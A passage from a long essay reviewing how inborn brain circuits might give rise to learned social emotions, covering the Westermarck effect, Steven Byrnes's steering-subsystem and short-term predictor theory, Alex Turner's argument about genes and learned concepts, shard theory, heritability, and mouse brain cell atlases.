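Wanting chocolate takes another step, because genes contain no information about chocolate. When a child eats some, her inborn circuits respond to the sugar. Her cortex is predicting what comes next, and their response gives it the right answer to learn from. After a few pieces, the cortex predicts sweetness at the sight of the wrapper, and the child reaches for it. The inborn circuits send several kinds of signal, so the cortex can also learn to mark things as painful, disgusting or comfortable. Something like this certainly happens, as when a dog learns that the sound of a tin opener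 predicts dinner and comes running.

But this kind of learning only attaches an existing reaction to new things. If the child had hoped for two cookies, it would produce disappointment, which she could feel just as well alone in the kitchen with a nearly empty packet. Her indignation is about Alice, and her taste buds don't provide the correct signal for learning that reaction.

The third and fourth routes explain why people everywhere share certain ideas. Pinker's *The Blank Slate* describes preschoolers who think that a dog altered to look like a cat is still a dog, but that a wooden toy boat recut as a toy car has become a car. Byrnes suggests that children arrive at the same idea of a hidden essence because they have the same learning algorithm and see the same kinds of plants and animals. Shared knowledge of fire is even easier to explain, since people teach each other. Both explanations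 are plausible, but they only explain beliefs. A child could learn exactly who has high status and what it brings them, but by Hume's argument this knowledge alone would not make her want status.

Byrnes treats language separately from shared culture, which it resembles, because groups of children have invented grammatical languages, as deaf children in Nicaragua did. He suggests that language comes from a combination of inborn attention to speech sounds, special settings in some cortical areas, and languages that have themselves adapted to what a cortex learns easily. Attention to speech sounds can't have helped the children in Nicaragua, because they were deaf.

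The fifth route is the two-process theory of how newborns learn about faces. Byrnes regards it as the chocolate mechanism with a more elaborate inborn circuit that detects a visual pattern instead of a taste. He thinks fear of snakes and sexual attraction might develop in the same way. But even a perfect face detector would respond identically to Alice with one cookie and Alice with two.

### Growing up together

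Imprinting is the clearest case of a time window, and Byrnes's human example is the Westermarck effect. In 1891 the Finnish anthropologist Edward Westermarck proposed that people who live closely together from early childhood develop an aversion to sex with each other. This aversion would prevent inbreeding, and it could be inborn without any genetic mechanism for recognizing relatives, because the other children around a small child are usually siblings. Freud thought instead that people naturally desire their relatives and need a taboo to stop them.

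*Incest Avoidance, the Incest Taboo, and Social Cohesion* (Shor and Simchai, 2009) reviews the best-known evidence for Westermarck's view. In northern Taiwan, some families used to adopt a young girl and raise her to marry their son. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf compared these "minor" marriages with ordinary arranged ones, in a sample of more than 14,000. The ordinary marriages produced 25 percent more children, and the minor ones were about two and a half times as likely to end in divorce. The differences were largest when the girl had arrived before the age of three. Justine McCabe found a similar pattern in a Lebanese village, where men who married a cousin on their father's side had often grown up with her. These couples had 23 percent fewer children than others and four times the divorce rate.

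Such marriages could be unhappy for other reasons. Adopted girls in Taiwan were often treated harshly, and neighbours ridiculed minor marriages. The couples also had more than four children on average, so at most they felt less attraction than other couples, not aversion.

The other famous case comes from the kibbutzim, Israeli collective communities that until the 1980s mostly raised children in groups of the same age. Each group ate, bathed and slept in one house. Joseph Shepher examined 2,769 married couples from 211 kibbutzim and found only 14 in which both partners came from the same group. None of those 14 couples had spent all of their first six years together. However, Shor (2015) notes in *The Westermarck Hypothesis and the Israeli Kibbutzim* that a reanalysis by Hartung found 14 to be close to the number one would expect, given how many other partners were available. Shepher also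 claimed that parents favoured marriages within the group, but his only evidence was one parent's joke. Several earlier studies had found that the kibbutzim discouraged romances within the group.

Marriage records don't show whom people found attractive, so Shor and Simchai interviewed 60 adults who had grown up in these groups. A third recalled strong attraction to at least one member of their group, and another fifth recalled moderate attraction. Only two described anything like aversion. Yet only three reported a full sexual relationship with someone from their group, and many said they hadn't wanted to damage the group. The interviews didn't systematically compare this attraction with what people felt towards outsiders, so growing up together may still have weakened it.

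Lieberman and Lobel surveyed 49 people from kibbutzim in 2012. Men who had spent more years with a woman from their group tended to be less attracted to her, but women tended to be more attracted to men they had spent more years with. Both this survey and the interviews found that people felt far worse about sex between siblings than about sex between members of a group. Kibbutz children spent much more time with their group than with their siblings, so time together can't fully explain these feelings. Shor thinks the social taboo explains the rest.

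Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, studied ordinary brothers and sisters, with more than 600 participants. They proposed that the brain estimates how closely related each familiar person is, and that this estimate governs both generosity and sexual aversion towards that person. The longer people had lived with an older sibling, the more generous they were to that sibling and the more disgusted by the idea of sex with them. For people with a younger sibling, having seen their own mother care for the newborn predicted these responses better than years together did. The researchers inferred that people had seen this care if the two siblings shared a mother and had lived together since the younger one's birth. Among 128 people with a younger sibling, this cue had a correlation of 0.32 with generosity. Years together had a correlation of 0.24, which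 fell to 0.04 once the researchers controlled for the maternal care cue.

Lieberman and colleagues argue that these cues must be inborn. A brain can't learn from experience which cues indicate a sibling, because it would already have to know who the siblings are to check a cue. The same difficulty arises for unfairness in the example of the two cookies.

However, their results count against a time window, because the total time that two siblings had lived together predicted their feelings better than the age at which they began. Luo (2011), in *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?*, tested for a window covering the first three years of life. In that study, 322 Chinese students who each had one sibling of the opposite sex read a story about a brother and sister who become lovers, and rated their discomfort and disgust on a scale from 2 to 14. An age gap of less than three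 years made a difference only for the 75 men who had not had the maternal cue, most of them younger brothers. Those close in age to their sister averaged 9.85, and the others averaged 7.15. This is weak support for a window, because an age gap is only an indirect measure of early contact and Luo found no effect in the other three groups. Luo had predicted that pattern, but partly by assuming that women are sensitive to a sibling's company at any age.

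A larger and more recent survey is harder to interpret. Babchishin, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Characteristics and risk factors for sibling incest*, questioned 1,863 adults, 13 percent of whom reported some sexual contact with a sibling. Closeness in childhood was associated with lower odds of contact, but the association vanished when the researchers adjusted for other factors, including disgust at incest and sexual interest in the sibling. Westermarck's effect is supposed to work through these feelings, so adjusting for them would hide it even if it were real. The researchers did find a small effect of closeness through reduced sexual interest. Having seen one's mother with the newborn made no measurable difference, with or without the adjustment. But much of the contact had happened in childhood, whereas Westermarck's hypothesis is about adult desire.

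The hypothesis also has a limited range. *Interrogating the Westermarck Hypothesis* (2007) objects that it can't explain why sibling incest and parent-child incest differ in frequency. A second proposed use of early experience has less support. Rantala and Marcinkowska (2011) reviewed the idea that people use their opposite-sex parent as a model for choosing a partner, and found little evidence for it.

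Growing up together probably reduces attraction somewhat. The symbol grounding problem is harder if this effect depends on the total time spent together than if it depends on an early window. With a window, genes would need to supply only a clock and a rule that treats whoever is familiar by the age of three as family. If total time counts, the brain has to keep a separate tally for each person. No inborn circuit represents a particular brother in advance, so his tally must somehow attach to a learned representation of him. The maternal cue is no easier, since a circuit that uses it has to pick out one particular woman and register what she is doing with the baby. The infant's own attachment might pick out the woman. Lieberman and colleagues assign the whole job to "monitoring circuitry" but don't explain how that circuitry would do it.

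### An answer to the cookie puzzle

Byrnes needed a seventh route for gratitude, sympathy, guilt and similar feelings, because no circuit below the cortex can tell on its own that someone has been slighted. He considered whether inborn detectors for faces and voices might be enough, and rejected this because, as far as he knew, people born deaf and blind have the normal range of social emotions. He found nothing helpful in the literature, so he made up a mechanism, which he labelled "wild speculation". It has three steps:

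1. A baby's cortex learns to predict the baby's own emotions, in the way that it learns to predict the taste of chocolate. Neurons that are often active together strengthen their connections, so the cortical neurons in this model become linked in both directions with the circuits that produce the emotions.
2. The cortex keeps looking for patterns, and discovers that the same model also predicts what other people feel. A toddler who knows what it is like to lose a toy can use that knowledge when her brother loses his. Because of the links from the first step, her inborn circuits now receive a signal whenever her cortex predicts that somebody else is angry or pleased.
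3. The brain learns to tell the two uses of the model apart. "I am angry" and "she is angry" can then have different effects.

When the child gets one cookie and Alice gets two, the child's cortex predicts one cookie's worth of pleasure for herself and something better for Alice. Her inborn circuits receive both predictions, which together set off jealousy and indignation. This reaction serves as a new right answer, from which the cortex gradually learns an idea of fairness. The idea improves her understanding of other people, which in turn improves the predictions her inborn circuits receive next time.

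This account is attractive because the genes have to specify so little. The inborn circuits need only a signal for how good things are about to be for the child, another for how good they will be for somebody else, and a rule that responds to the difference. They need no information about cookies, Alice or fairness. The child's cortex makes the same prediction whether she sees Alice's plate or works out from the crumbs what Alice got, so the circuits respond the same way.

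However, a rule that responds only to the difference would make her indignant far too often. A child whose grandmother is overjoyed by a present is usually pleased for her, even if the child has no present. Byrnes says the reaction depends on the emotional context but doesn't explain how an inborn circuit would receive that context. His account also implies that the child should mind much less if she knows Alice can't stand cookies, since the second one would then give Alice no pleasure. Many children would probably object anyway. Byrnes could reply that they had already learned a general idea of fairness, but then it is hard to say what observation would count against his account.

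The third step has the most serious gap. If the same cortical neurons represent a person's own anger and somebody else's, the inborn circuits receive the same signal in both cases and need something else to mark whose anger it is. But "somebody else" is a learned concept, so the marker raises the original puzzle again on a smaller scale. In 2019 Byrnes wrote only that the brain somehow learns the difference. He published a detailed proposal for how it does so in 2024.

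### Why the correction matters

Byrnes later corrected "amygdala" to "hypothalamus and brainstem", which affects the argument as well as the anatomy. In the original version, the amygdala contained the inborn rule for indignation and could also learn what the cortex's signals meant. Because one structure did both, the essay didn't have to explain how a circuit with fixed reactions could come to use learned signals.

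In his later division of the brain, the amygdala belongs to the learning subsystem, so it can't be the original source of indignation. The hypothalamus and brainstem can be, which fits the finding that hamsters and rats still wanted to play without a cortex. But these structures learn too little to work out over the years which cortical patterns mean that Alice is happy, or that the anger is hers.

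The seventh route therefore needs another component between the two that learns what the cortex's patterns predict and passes this on through connections that genes can lay down in advance. The amygdala is an obvious candidate for part of this work, but not for the role Byrnes first gave it.

### People born deaf and blind

Byrnes gave no source for his claim about people born deaf and blind. Very little research exists on them, and most of it is about facial expressions. *The role of visual experience in the production of emotional facial expressions* (Valente, Theurel and Gentaz, 2017) reviewed 21 studies of blind people, a few of which included deaf-blind children. In one, the ethologist Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt watched a boy of five and a girl of seven, both born deaf and blind. They showed the same spontaneous expressions as other children, especially when they were happy.

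The evidence on people who are blind but can hear is much better. Seventeen of the studies found that blind and sighted people spontaneously make the same pattern of expressions, although blind people have more trouble posing an expression on request. Blind babies smile at a parent's voice from their fourth week. In 2008 Jessica Tracy and David Matsumoto reported that judo athletes blind from birth displayed pride after winning and shame after losing, much as sighted athletes did. But some studies found differences. When researchers asked about 22 blind babies aged 9 to 12 months, only six protested or cried when their mother left the room, which sighted babies often do. In another study, blind adults who recalled being afraid described only danger to themselves, whereas sighted adults described danger to someone else as often as danger to themselves.

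So sight isn't necessary for smiling or anger, and probably isn't for pride. Byrnes's argument, however, depends on guilt, gratitude and sympathy. Whether these emotions occur in their ordinary form in people who have never seen or heard anyone is still largely unknown, because observations of two children smiling can't settle the question.

Even if the claim is true, it rules out less than he thought. It would show that no social emotion depends on seeing faces or hearing voices. But a deaf-blind child still feels her mother's arms, warmth and breathing, and inborn circuits could respond to those. Development may also have several starting points, any one of which is enough. Faces could start the process in most children and touch in those who can't see, much as a person can learn to read from print or from Braille. Social emotions could therefore still have a two-process origin, as long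 as the inborn detectors covered more than one sense.

### Attachment, status and guilt

The routes with good independent evidence are direct wiring, supervised learning and, in birds, two-process learning with a time window. Together they could explain much of infant attachment, including the liking for softness and the recognition of one particular face. But a time window in infancy doesn't explain why people fall in love as adults.

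An inborn wish for status is harder to explain. Supervised learning could produce only a learned wish, like the taste for broccoli. Empathetic grounding, as Byrnes described it in 2019, does not seem to supply an inborn one either, because the inborn circuits receive a signal about how other people feel but not about what prompts the feeling. A girl's circuits would receive the same signal from a classmate laughing at her as from one laughing with her, because both are enjoying themselves equally.

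Empathetic grounding does meet one requirement for explaining guilt, because it can start from a thought. A boy who has broken his sister's model aeroplane can imagine her face when she finds it, and his inborn circuits will receive the prediction that she will be miserable. But they would receive the same prediction if the cat had broken it, and then he would only feel sorry for her. The difference is that he did it, and having done something is another learned concept. And if he glues the wing back so well that she never notices, his cortex has no misery to predict, yet he may still feel guilty every time she shows the aeroplane to a friend.

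## Learned predictors trained by inborn reactions, 2020 to 2022

The boy with the model aeroplane can feel guilty only if something inborn responds to his learned knowledge that he broke something his sister loved. In July 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* that genes cannot build a circuit that detects such thoughts. The essay is the sharpest statement of the puzzle about the two cookies, which Turner came to through artificial neural networks. Before engineers train a network, they can't write a program to read off how many trees it has detected, because they don't know which of its units will come to represent trees. He thought the same obstacle applies to genes and brains.

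### Why genes cannot point to "death"

Turner's main example is the fear of death, and his argument has four steps:

1. People learn concepts such as death, status and cheating during their lives.
2. Which neurons will represent such a concept in a particular person is unpredictable before that person has learned it.
3. An inborn circuit that responds to the concept would need a connection to those neurons.
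4. Genes therefore cannot specify a circuit that fires when someone thinks about death and stays silent otherwise.

Turner believes that no inborn circuit can detect certain other thoughts, including thoughts about one's family, about cheating on a partner, and about whether somebody has higher status. Like Byrnes, he accepts that genes can specify responses to sensory input, so an inborn circuit could reward a baby for looking at a cute face. He infers that most human values and biases come from fairly simple inborn machinery, such as general reward circuits and the settings of the learning system.

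Much of what looks like fear of death doesn't require a concept of death, since heights and suffocation frighten small children. But a letter from a hospital can terrify a person who feels well, so the concept must matter sometimes.

The claim that neurons' roles are unpredictable is more open to doubt. Perhaps a given concept ends up in roughly the same place in everybody, where an inborn circuit could detect it. Turner rejects this because people born blind have very differently organised brains and still care about other people, but the evidence is less clear than he assumed. In 2020 Apurva Ratan Murty and colleagues asked people born blind to feel 3D-printed faces and other objects. The faces produced the strongest response in about the same patch of cortex that responds when sighted people see faces. So at least one category has a fairly predictable location, though nobody has found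 a patch for death or status. Even a patch like this contains millions of neurons, and which of them represent Alice surely differs from one brain to the next.

The third step is the weakest because the connection doesn't have to exist at birth. A commenter on Turner's essay suggested that genes specify a crude detector that happens to be active alongside the right concept for long enough that a learning system can link the two. Imprinting works like this. Turner replied that a gosling can see its mother, so she was never inaccessible in his sense, and asked what crude signal could reliably accompany the thought that somebody is cheating. Another commenter proposed that the body provides the link, because the cortex learns to predict the body's state and so the thought of an armed stranger already activates older fear circuits. Turner accepted that some of this probably happens but wanted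 evidence that it extends to abstract concepts.

He first put the chance at less than 4 percent that evolution had found a way around the obstacle. He raised it to 8 percent after talking with the researcher Richard Ngo, then lowered it to 3 percent, partly because of an old criticism of Lorenz. Lorenz had treated chicks' pecking as inborn, but the psychologist Zing-Yang Kuo had traced it to movements the embryo makes inside the egg. Kuo's finding is a good reason to distrust the word "innate", but it has little to do with where a brain stores its concepts.

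Turner's conclusion is convincing if it means only that genes cannot wire a circuit to the concept of death in advance. Inborn circuits might still come to respond to the concept, because genes might build a second learning system that finds the neurons that represent it. Byrnes had been working on such a theory since 2020.

### Two subsystems

In *My computational framework for the brain* (2020), Byrnes suggested that inborn circuits reward the cortex for making the body cringe just before pain. The cortex would then also produce a slight cringe at the thought of pain, and the inborn circuits could detect that cringe. He later withdrew this mechanism and replaced it with a theory published in a 2022 series of essays, which he has revised several times since.

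*Two subsystems* (revised January 2026) compares the steering subsystem to tax software, which consists largely of specific rules, such as which forms to attach for a customer in Texas. A biological rule might be to raise goosebumps in the cold. When an animal is undernourished, a set of rules makes it hungry, starts rewarding it for finding food, lowers its fertility and dulls its sense of pain. The learning subsystem has few such rules and an enormous number of adjustable connections. A squirrel and a person could have much the same kind of learning subsystem, yet one buries nuts and the other seeks status because their steering subsystems reward different things.

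The theory also explains why the brain processes each sense twice. A mouse's visual cortex may learn to represent a diving bird, but genes can't connect those neurons to the circuit for running away, so the mouse also needs an inborn detector in the brainstem. Byrnes thinks any animal with a learning cortex needs this duplication, whereas the neuroscientist David Linden has cited it as an example of clumsy design by evolution. The duplication is some evidence for the theory, but a second system could also be useful just because it is fast.

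A reader objected that some newborn behaviour seems too complicated for the brainstem and hypothalamus to control. Virginia opossums are born after 11 to 13 days in the womb, climb into their mother's pouch and attach to a teat. Byrnes replied that infant rats without a cortex apparently suckle normally. He added that an animal could find a teat by moving towards a stronger smell and turning at random whenever it hits an obstacle. This explanation is plausible but untested in opossums.

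### The short-term predictor

The steering subsystem needs some way to respond to what the cortex has learned. Byrnes's answer is a small learning circuit that he describes in *The short-term predictor* (revised January 2026). He also calls such circuits "thought assessors" when they forecast inborn reactions. Each has three kinds of connection:

- *Context*: a large number of signals from the cortex and elsewhere, most of them irrelevant.
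- *Output*: a single signal, which forecasts one inborn reaction.
- *Ground truth*: a signal from the steering subsystem that reports what the reaction should have been.

Byrnes's example is a golfer who often gets hit in the face half a second after somebody shouts "Fore!" The blow makes him flinch, and this inborn reaction supplies the ground truth. The predictor strengthens the connections of whichever context signals tend to be active about 0.3 seconds before the blow. After enough repetitions, the shout alone makes him flinch. In neurons, this would require a synapse that changes according to the activity of three cells, which carry the context, the output and the ground truth.

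Genes could also build a circuit that triggers a flinch, without any learning, when something rapidly gets bigger in the field of view. This circuit would work from birth, and an animal could have both it and a learned predictor. But only the predictor can learn about a particular low doorway or use the knowledge that someone is playing golf. Because its learning is supervised, it also learns faster than a system that receives only rewards and punishments.

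This design avoids Turner's obstacle. Although the neurons that represent golf differ from brain to brain, a flinch predictor's output means the same thing in every brain. Genes can therefore connect that output to the flinch circuit, and the circuit back to the predictor, before the animal has learned anything. The context signals need only reach the predictor in large numbers, because it learns which ones predict a flinch.

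### Four spiders and a word

A simple version of the learning rule is

new weight = old weight + rate × (actual reaction − predicted reaction) × input

Each weight is the strength of one context signal's connection to the output, and the prediction is the sum of the active inputs, each multiplied by its weight. In 1972, Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a theory of conditioning that used a rule of almost the same form.

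Suppose a girl has an inborn circuit that raises her arousal from 0 to 1 when something small scuttles suddenly past her. (Psychologists disagree about whether people are born with a fear of spiders or only a tendency to notice them, but the example doesn't depend on this.) A predictor of arousal receives two signals from her cortex. One represents spiders and equals 1 when she sees a spider or hears the word "spider". The other represents the bathroom. The learning rate is 0.4, and both weights start at 0.

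| Event | Predicted arousal | Actual arousal | "Spider" weight afterwards | "Bathroom" weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider in the bathroom | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Bathroom without a spider | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Spider in the garden | 0.40 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| Spider in the bathroom | 0.88 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| Spider in the garden | 0.69 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.29 |

The first spider raises both weights equally, because nothing yet shows whether the spider or the bathroom mattered. The quiet visit then lowers the bathroom's weight, and the spiders in the garden raise only the spider's. When she meets the second spider in the bathroom, the prediction is 0.64 + 0.24 = 0.88, which is nearly right, so the weights barely change.

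That night her brother whispers "spider" in their dark bedroom. The cortical pattern for spiders becomes active, and the predictor outputs 1 × 0.81 = 0.81. Her inborn circuit cannot interpret the word, and nothing is scuttling, but the circuit receives the prediction and her heart speeds up.

The example works because the same cortical pattern is active for the word and for the animal. The cortex had to learn this connection separately, by ordinary prediction, and the predictor uses it. If the sight and the word shared no neurons in her cortex, she would learn nothing about the word from seeing four silent spiders.

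### When the forecast sets off the reaction

In the bedroom, the prediction causes the reaction it predicts. Byrnes proposes that inborn circuits switch between two modes. When they receive direct evidence, such as pain or a scuttling shape, they set the reaction themselves and send its value back as the ground truth. Otherwise, the prediction sets the reaction, and the circuits send back a copy of the prediction. The girl's arousal is then 0.81, the same as the prediction, so the error is zero and her weights don't change.

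This second mode also lets a circuit that predicts only a fraction of a second ahead prepare the body for something much later. Until direct evidence arrives, each output serves as the correct answer for the one just before it, so the predictor learns to give the eventual answer as early as it can. For example, a man on a bus to a restaurant has the thought "I'm getting lunch", and he still has it at the first bite. Once eating has trained the predictor to link that thought with digestion, his stomach can start preparing while he is on the bus.

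If nothing happens for long enough, the inborn circuits end the reaction anyway. In the bedroom, this would set the girl's actual arousal to 0 and lower the spider weight from 0.81 to 0.49. Byrnes thinks this explains how the psychiatrist David Burns lost his fear of heights as a schoolboy. Burns says his drama teacher had him stand at the top of a tall ladder. He was terrified for about a quarter of an hour, and then the fear suddenly vanished and didn't come back.

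This is one man's recollection, and fears often return after treatment, especially in a new setting. The rule can also partly explain this return. If the girl always practises in her therapist's office, the office can acquire a negative weight that cancels some of the spider's weight. She will then be calm in the office but still frightened at home.

### Where the predictors might be

In a standard textbook example of this kind of learning, a rat that hears a tone just before an electric shock soon freezes at the tone alone, and the connections that carry the tone into its amygdala become stronger. Byrnes claims more specifically that the brain has an array of predictors, each with its own teaching signal. He places most of them in the striatum and some related structures, including part of the amygdala. Most of this tissue would predict valence, the brain's running signal of how good or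 bad the current thought or situation is. Smaller parts would hold dozens or hundreds of predictors for bodily reactions such as goosebumps, freezing and the release of stress hormones.

Byrnes proposes that dopamine neurons carry the ground truth. According to a theory from the 1990s that most neuroscientists accept, dopamine signals the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. In *Dopamine-supervised learning in mammals and fruit flies* (2021, revised December 2024), Byrnes agrees that some dopamine neurons do this, but proposes that others each train the predictor for one reaction. If a man bites into something unexpectedly salty, his brainstem receives taste signals indicating that he should already have been salivating. A dopamine signal then corrects the predictor for salivation, even if he is delighted by the salt.

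Byrnes calls the evidence from mammals indirect. In 2023 Lischinsky and colleagues found that two groups of amygdala cells with different embryonic origins were active in different situations and had different targets, as one would expect if each were genetically dedicated to its own reaction. Other researchers have found dopamine neurons that fire in response to unpleasant events. A signal that trains an animal to freeze should rise at such moments, whereas a single reward signal should fall. But none of these studies shows that a particular dopamine neuron signals what a particular reaction should have been.

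An experiment published by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge in 2013 is better evidence that the brain forecasts more than whether something will be good or bad. They repeatedly made a lever appear in a rat's cage just before squirting water as salty as the Dead Sea into the rat's mouth. The rats learned to turn away from the lever. Robinson and Berridge then gave them drugs that made their bodies crave salt for the first time. When the lever next appeared, the rats went up to it and nibbled it, although they had not tasted salt since the craving began. If they had learned only that the lever was bad, they should have avoided it. They must have learned that salt followed the lever, and something else in the brain then combined this with the body's current need.

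The clearest evidence for separate teaching signals comes from fruit flies. The mushroom body, the fly's brain centre for learning about smells, has about 2,000 neurons on each side that carry odour information. Their fibres run through 15 compartments, each with its own dopamine neurons and output neurons. When the odour neurons and dopamine neurons are active at nearly the same time, the connections from the odour neurons to the output neurons change. The Asterisk essay counts about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron and takes them as a sign that an ancient structure can train many different assessors within one brain.

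*Dopamine-mediated interactions between short- and long-term memory dynamics* (2024) supports part of this. It recorded the electrical activity of neurons in more than 500 living flies. One group of dopamine neurons responded both to the inborn value of an odour or a punishment and to the value the fly had learned. This resembles Byrnes's two modes, in which the ground truth sometimes comes from direct evidence and sometimes from an earlier prediction.

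Having many kinds of dopamine neuron doesn't prove that each teaches a separate reaction. Jiang and Litwin-Kumar built a model of the mushroom body in which the whole population of neurons, rather than any single one, carries the difference between actual and expected reward. The variety could then be a way of spreading one general signal over many cells. The compartments also seem to control mostly whether a fly approaches or avoids something, rather than many separate bodily reactions. The last common ancestor of flies and people lived about 600 million years ago. Flies show that a brain can have several teaching signals side by side, which makes Byrnes's proposal for mammals more plausible but doesn't confirm it.

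### Why the learner does not escape the rules

The inborn rules are crude enough that a powerful learner finds some ways around them. People invented artificial sweeteners, which satisfy the inborn taste for sugar without supplying any, and they can cheer themselves up with daydreams.

But this can go only so far, because a person can't retrain the predictors just by wanting to. If the girl reads that house spiders are harmless and believes it, the belief alone doesn't change her weight for "spider", which changes only when her arousal differs from the prediction. This fits the common experience of fearing something one knows is safe. Byrnes also points out that people can't salivate or widen their pupils at will, as they can wiggle a thumb. They have to do it indirectly, for example by imagining a lemon. Even that works only for a while, because the inborn circuits eventually detect that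 no food has arrived and correct the prediction.

More seriously, this correction could remove reactions that a species needs. If the girl hears a hundred bedtime stories about spiders and no spider appears, her inborn circuits end the fear reaction each time, and the pattern for "story" acquires a negative weight. She learns to fear spiders but not stories about them, which is useful. But the same process could affect how she responds to other people. When her brother loses his favourite toy, her predictors forecast distress because she has lost toys herself. Her own toys are all still there, so she should learn that other people's losses are not hers and stop feeling anything about them.

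A better learner would make this distinction sooner, so the theory as it stood in 2022 seems to predict that clever people have little sympathy. In a later proposal, Byrnes tries to prevent this by giving inborn circuits some control over attention and the rate of learning.

### Shard theory

Turner and Quintin Pope, then a graduate student at Oregon State University, had meanwhile developed their own account of how crude rewards could produce human values. They published the main essay on it, *The shard theory of human values*, in September 2022. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations. In their example, a baby drinks juice, and the sugar activates an inborn reward circuit. The reward strengthens the brain activity that led to the drink, such as whatever made the baby reach for a pouch in view. Later the sight of juice makes the child want it,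 and as the child's understanding grows, the same shard can lead to more elaborate plans, such as asking an adult to go to the shop.

An adult would have many shards. A woman's concern for her friends may strongly affect what she does at a party but hardly influence her while she fills in a tax form. When several shards are active at once, they pull a decision in different directions. Turner and Pope thought that most shards pursue a goal only in the limited sense that a bacterium or a thermostat does.

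Shard theory draws heavily on Byrnes, as its developers acknowledged. Both hold that the cortex learns from scratch, that inborn reward circuits are fairly simple, and that genes can't point to learned concepts. Turner and Pope were more interested than Byrnes in how a person's values conflict and bargain, how biases might arise from ordinary learning, and whether the same process would occur in artificial systems.

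The two accounts also seem to differ in what inborn circuits do after childhood. In shard theory, reward mainly strengthens certain habits of thought, which can then keep influencing decisions without further reward. In Byrnes's account, the steering subsystem responds to thoughts throughout life, and its current state affects how good or bad each one seems. Robinson and Berridge's rats fit Byrnes's account more easily, since a change in the body reversed the value of the lever at once. A defender of shard theory could reply that the rats had an inborn craving for salt and used what they had learned to satisfy it. A value with no such direct connection to the body, such as loyalty to a friend, would be a better test.

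### The argument from heritability

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller thought that both accounts gave genes too small a role. *The heritability of human values* (2022) criticises shard theory with findings from behaviour genetics. Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a population that is associated with genetic differences. Researchers estimate it mainly by comparing identical twins with fraternal twins. In 2015 Tinca Polderman and colleagues combined fifty years of twin studies and found an average heritability of 49 percent across all traits. Political and religious attitudes are moderately heritable too. Miller also emphasised that the heritability of many psychological traits increases with age, although one might expect experience to make genes matter less.

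The rule from the spider example shows how heritable values could develop without inborn concepts. Suppose the girl has a cousin whose inborn circuits raise arousal only to 0.5 when something scuttles past. If the cousin had the same encounters, the weight for "spider" would end up at 0.41 instead of 0.81. Halving the inborn reaction halves the learned fear, although neither child's genes specify anything about spiders beyond a scuttling shape. A general difference in arousal would also affect how each child came to feel about crowds, strangers and travel. The increase in heritability with age also fits this account, because adults choose their own friends and surroundings, and a timid person can choose quiet ones.

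Genes must influence some behaviour indirectly in this way. In 1990 Robert Plomin and colleagues found that genes influence how much television young children watch, and no gene can have evolved to represent television. But it is harder to show that particular values come from the strength of particular drives. In 2008 Douglas Oxley and colleagues reported that people with stronger bodily reactions to threatening pictures and sudden noises held more conservative views on some issues. Bert Bakker and colleagues repeated the work with larger samples in 2020 and could not reproduce the result. The reply to Miller therefore shows only that heritable values are compatible with crude drives.

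Miller's second objection, made in discussion with Turner and Pope, was that genes reliably build spines and eyes without being able to inspect the finished result, so it shouldn't matter that they can't inspect a finished brain. He pointed out that jumping spiders have extra eyes that detect predators behind them, and in his view this body plan already encodes a fear of death. The reply was that evolution can favour animals that avoid dying, but the question is how each animal then develops. Genes can build the same blink reflex in every baby because the reflex doesn't depend on anything the baby has learned, but to produce a fear of death they have to work through whatever the child comes to understand about death.

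Turner illustrated this with an invented case. Some frogs learn that a certain undercurrent is dangerous, but it has no fixed look or feel that an inborn circuit could detect. Evolution might fail to give them an inborn fear of it, even if that fear would save many of them. Biologists would see only the many dangers that frogs avoid by instinct and would have no reason to suspect that a useful fear was missing. This is a fair warning about judging evolution's power by its successes, though it also makes Turner's position hard to test.

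One reply to Miller's essay includes a guess that describing the inborn reward circuits would take thousands of lines of computer code, while describing everything an adult likes and wants would take millions or billions. Thousands of lines could describe much more than hunger and pain. If some describe inborn reactions to other people, the dispute with Miller is largely about how many such reactions there are and how specific they are.

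Heritability cannot show whether guilt has an inborn basis, because it measures only how much genetic differences explain the differences between people. Nearly everyone is born with two legs, so genetic differences explain very little of the variation in how many legs people have, even though legs depend on genes. If all children were born with the same inborn basis for guilt, twin studies would not detect it.

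## Cell atlases and the circuits of attachment, 1992 to 2026

Biologists can now look in the brain's cells for an inborn basis for guilt or love. Twin studies can't show whether one exists. If genes build social motives below the cortex and the cortex is left to learn, the structures below it should look highly specialised, while the areas of the cortex should look much alike.

### Sorting cells by the genes they use

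Different kinds of cell copy different genes into RNA. To find the brain's cell types, researchers take small pieces of tissue, separate the cells or their nuclei, and read the RNA in each. A computer then groups the cells with similar RNA, and each group counts as a type.

In *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023) sorted 4.4 million nuclei from 92 places in the brains of 55 mice into 4,998 types by gene activity. They kept splitting groups as long as at least three genes distinguished the parts. Neurons made up 97 percent of the types. They also located many of the types in thin slices of brain. Of the brain's twelve main regions, the midbrain (the top of the brainstem) had the most types, followed by the hypothalamus and then the two lower parts of the brainstem.

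In *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023) found 5,322 types among about 4 million mouse cells and sorted most of the neurons into six broad groups. Excitatory neurons make the neurons they connect to more likely to fire, and inhibitory neurons make them less likely to fire.

| Neurons | Types |
|---|---|
| Excitatory, in the cortex, hippocampus and smell areas | 517 |
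| Inhibitory, in the cortex, striatum and nearby areas | 1,051 |
| Both kinds, in the hypothalamus and part of the amygdala | 1,404 |
| Excitatory, in the thalamus and a small neighbouring area | 148 |
| Excitatory, dopamine and serotonin neurons, in the midbrain and hindbrain | 1,431 |
| Inhibitory, in the midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum | 1,040 |

(Some types appear in both the second and third rows.) So the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain have far more cell types than the cortex, although the cortex is much larger. Undersampling of the cortex can't explain the difference, because Yao and colleagues examined many more cells from there than from anywhere else.

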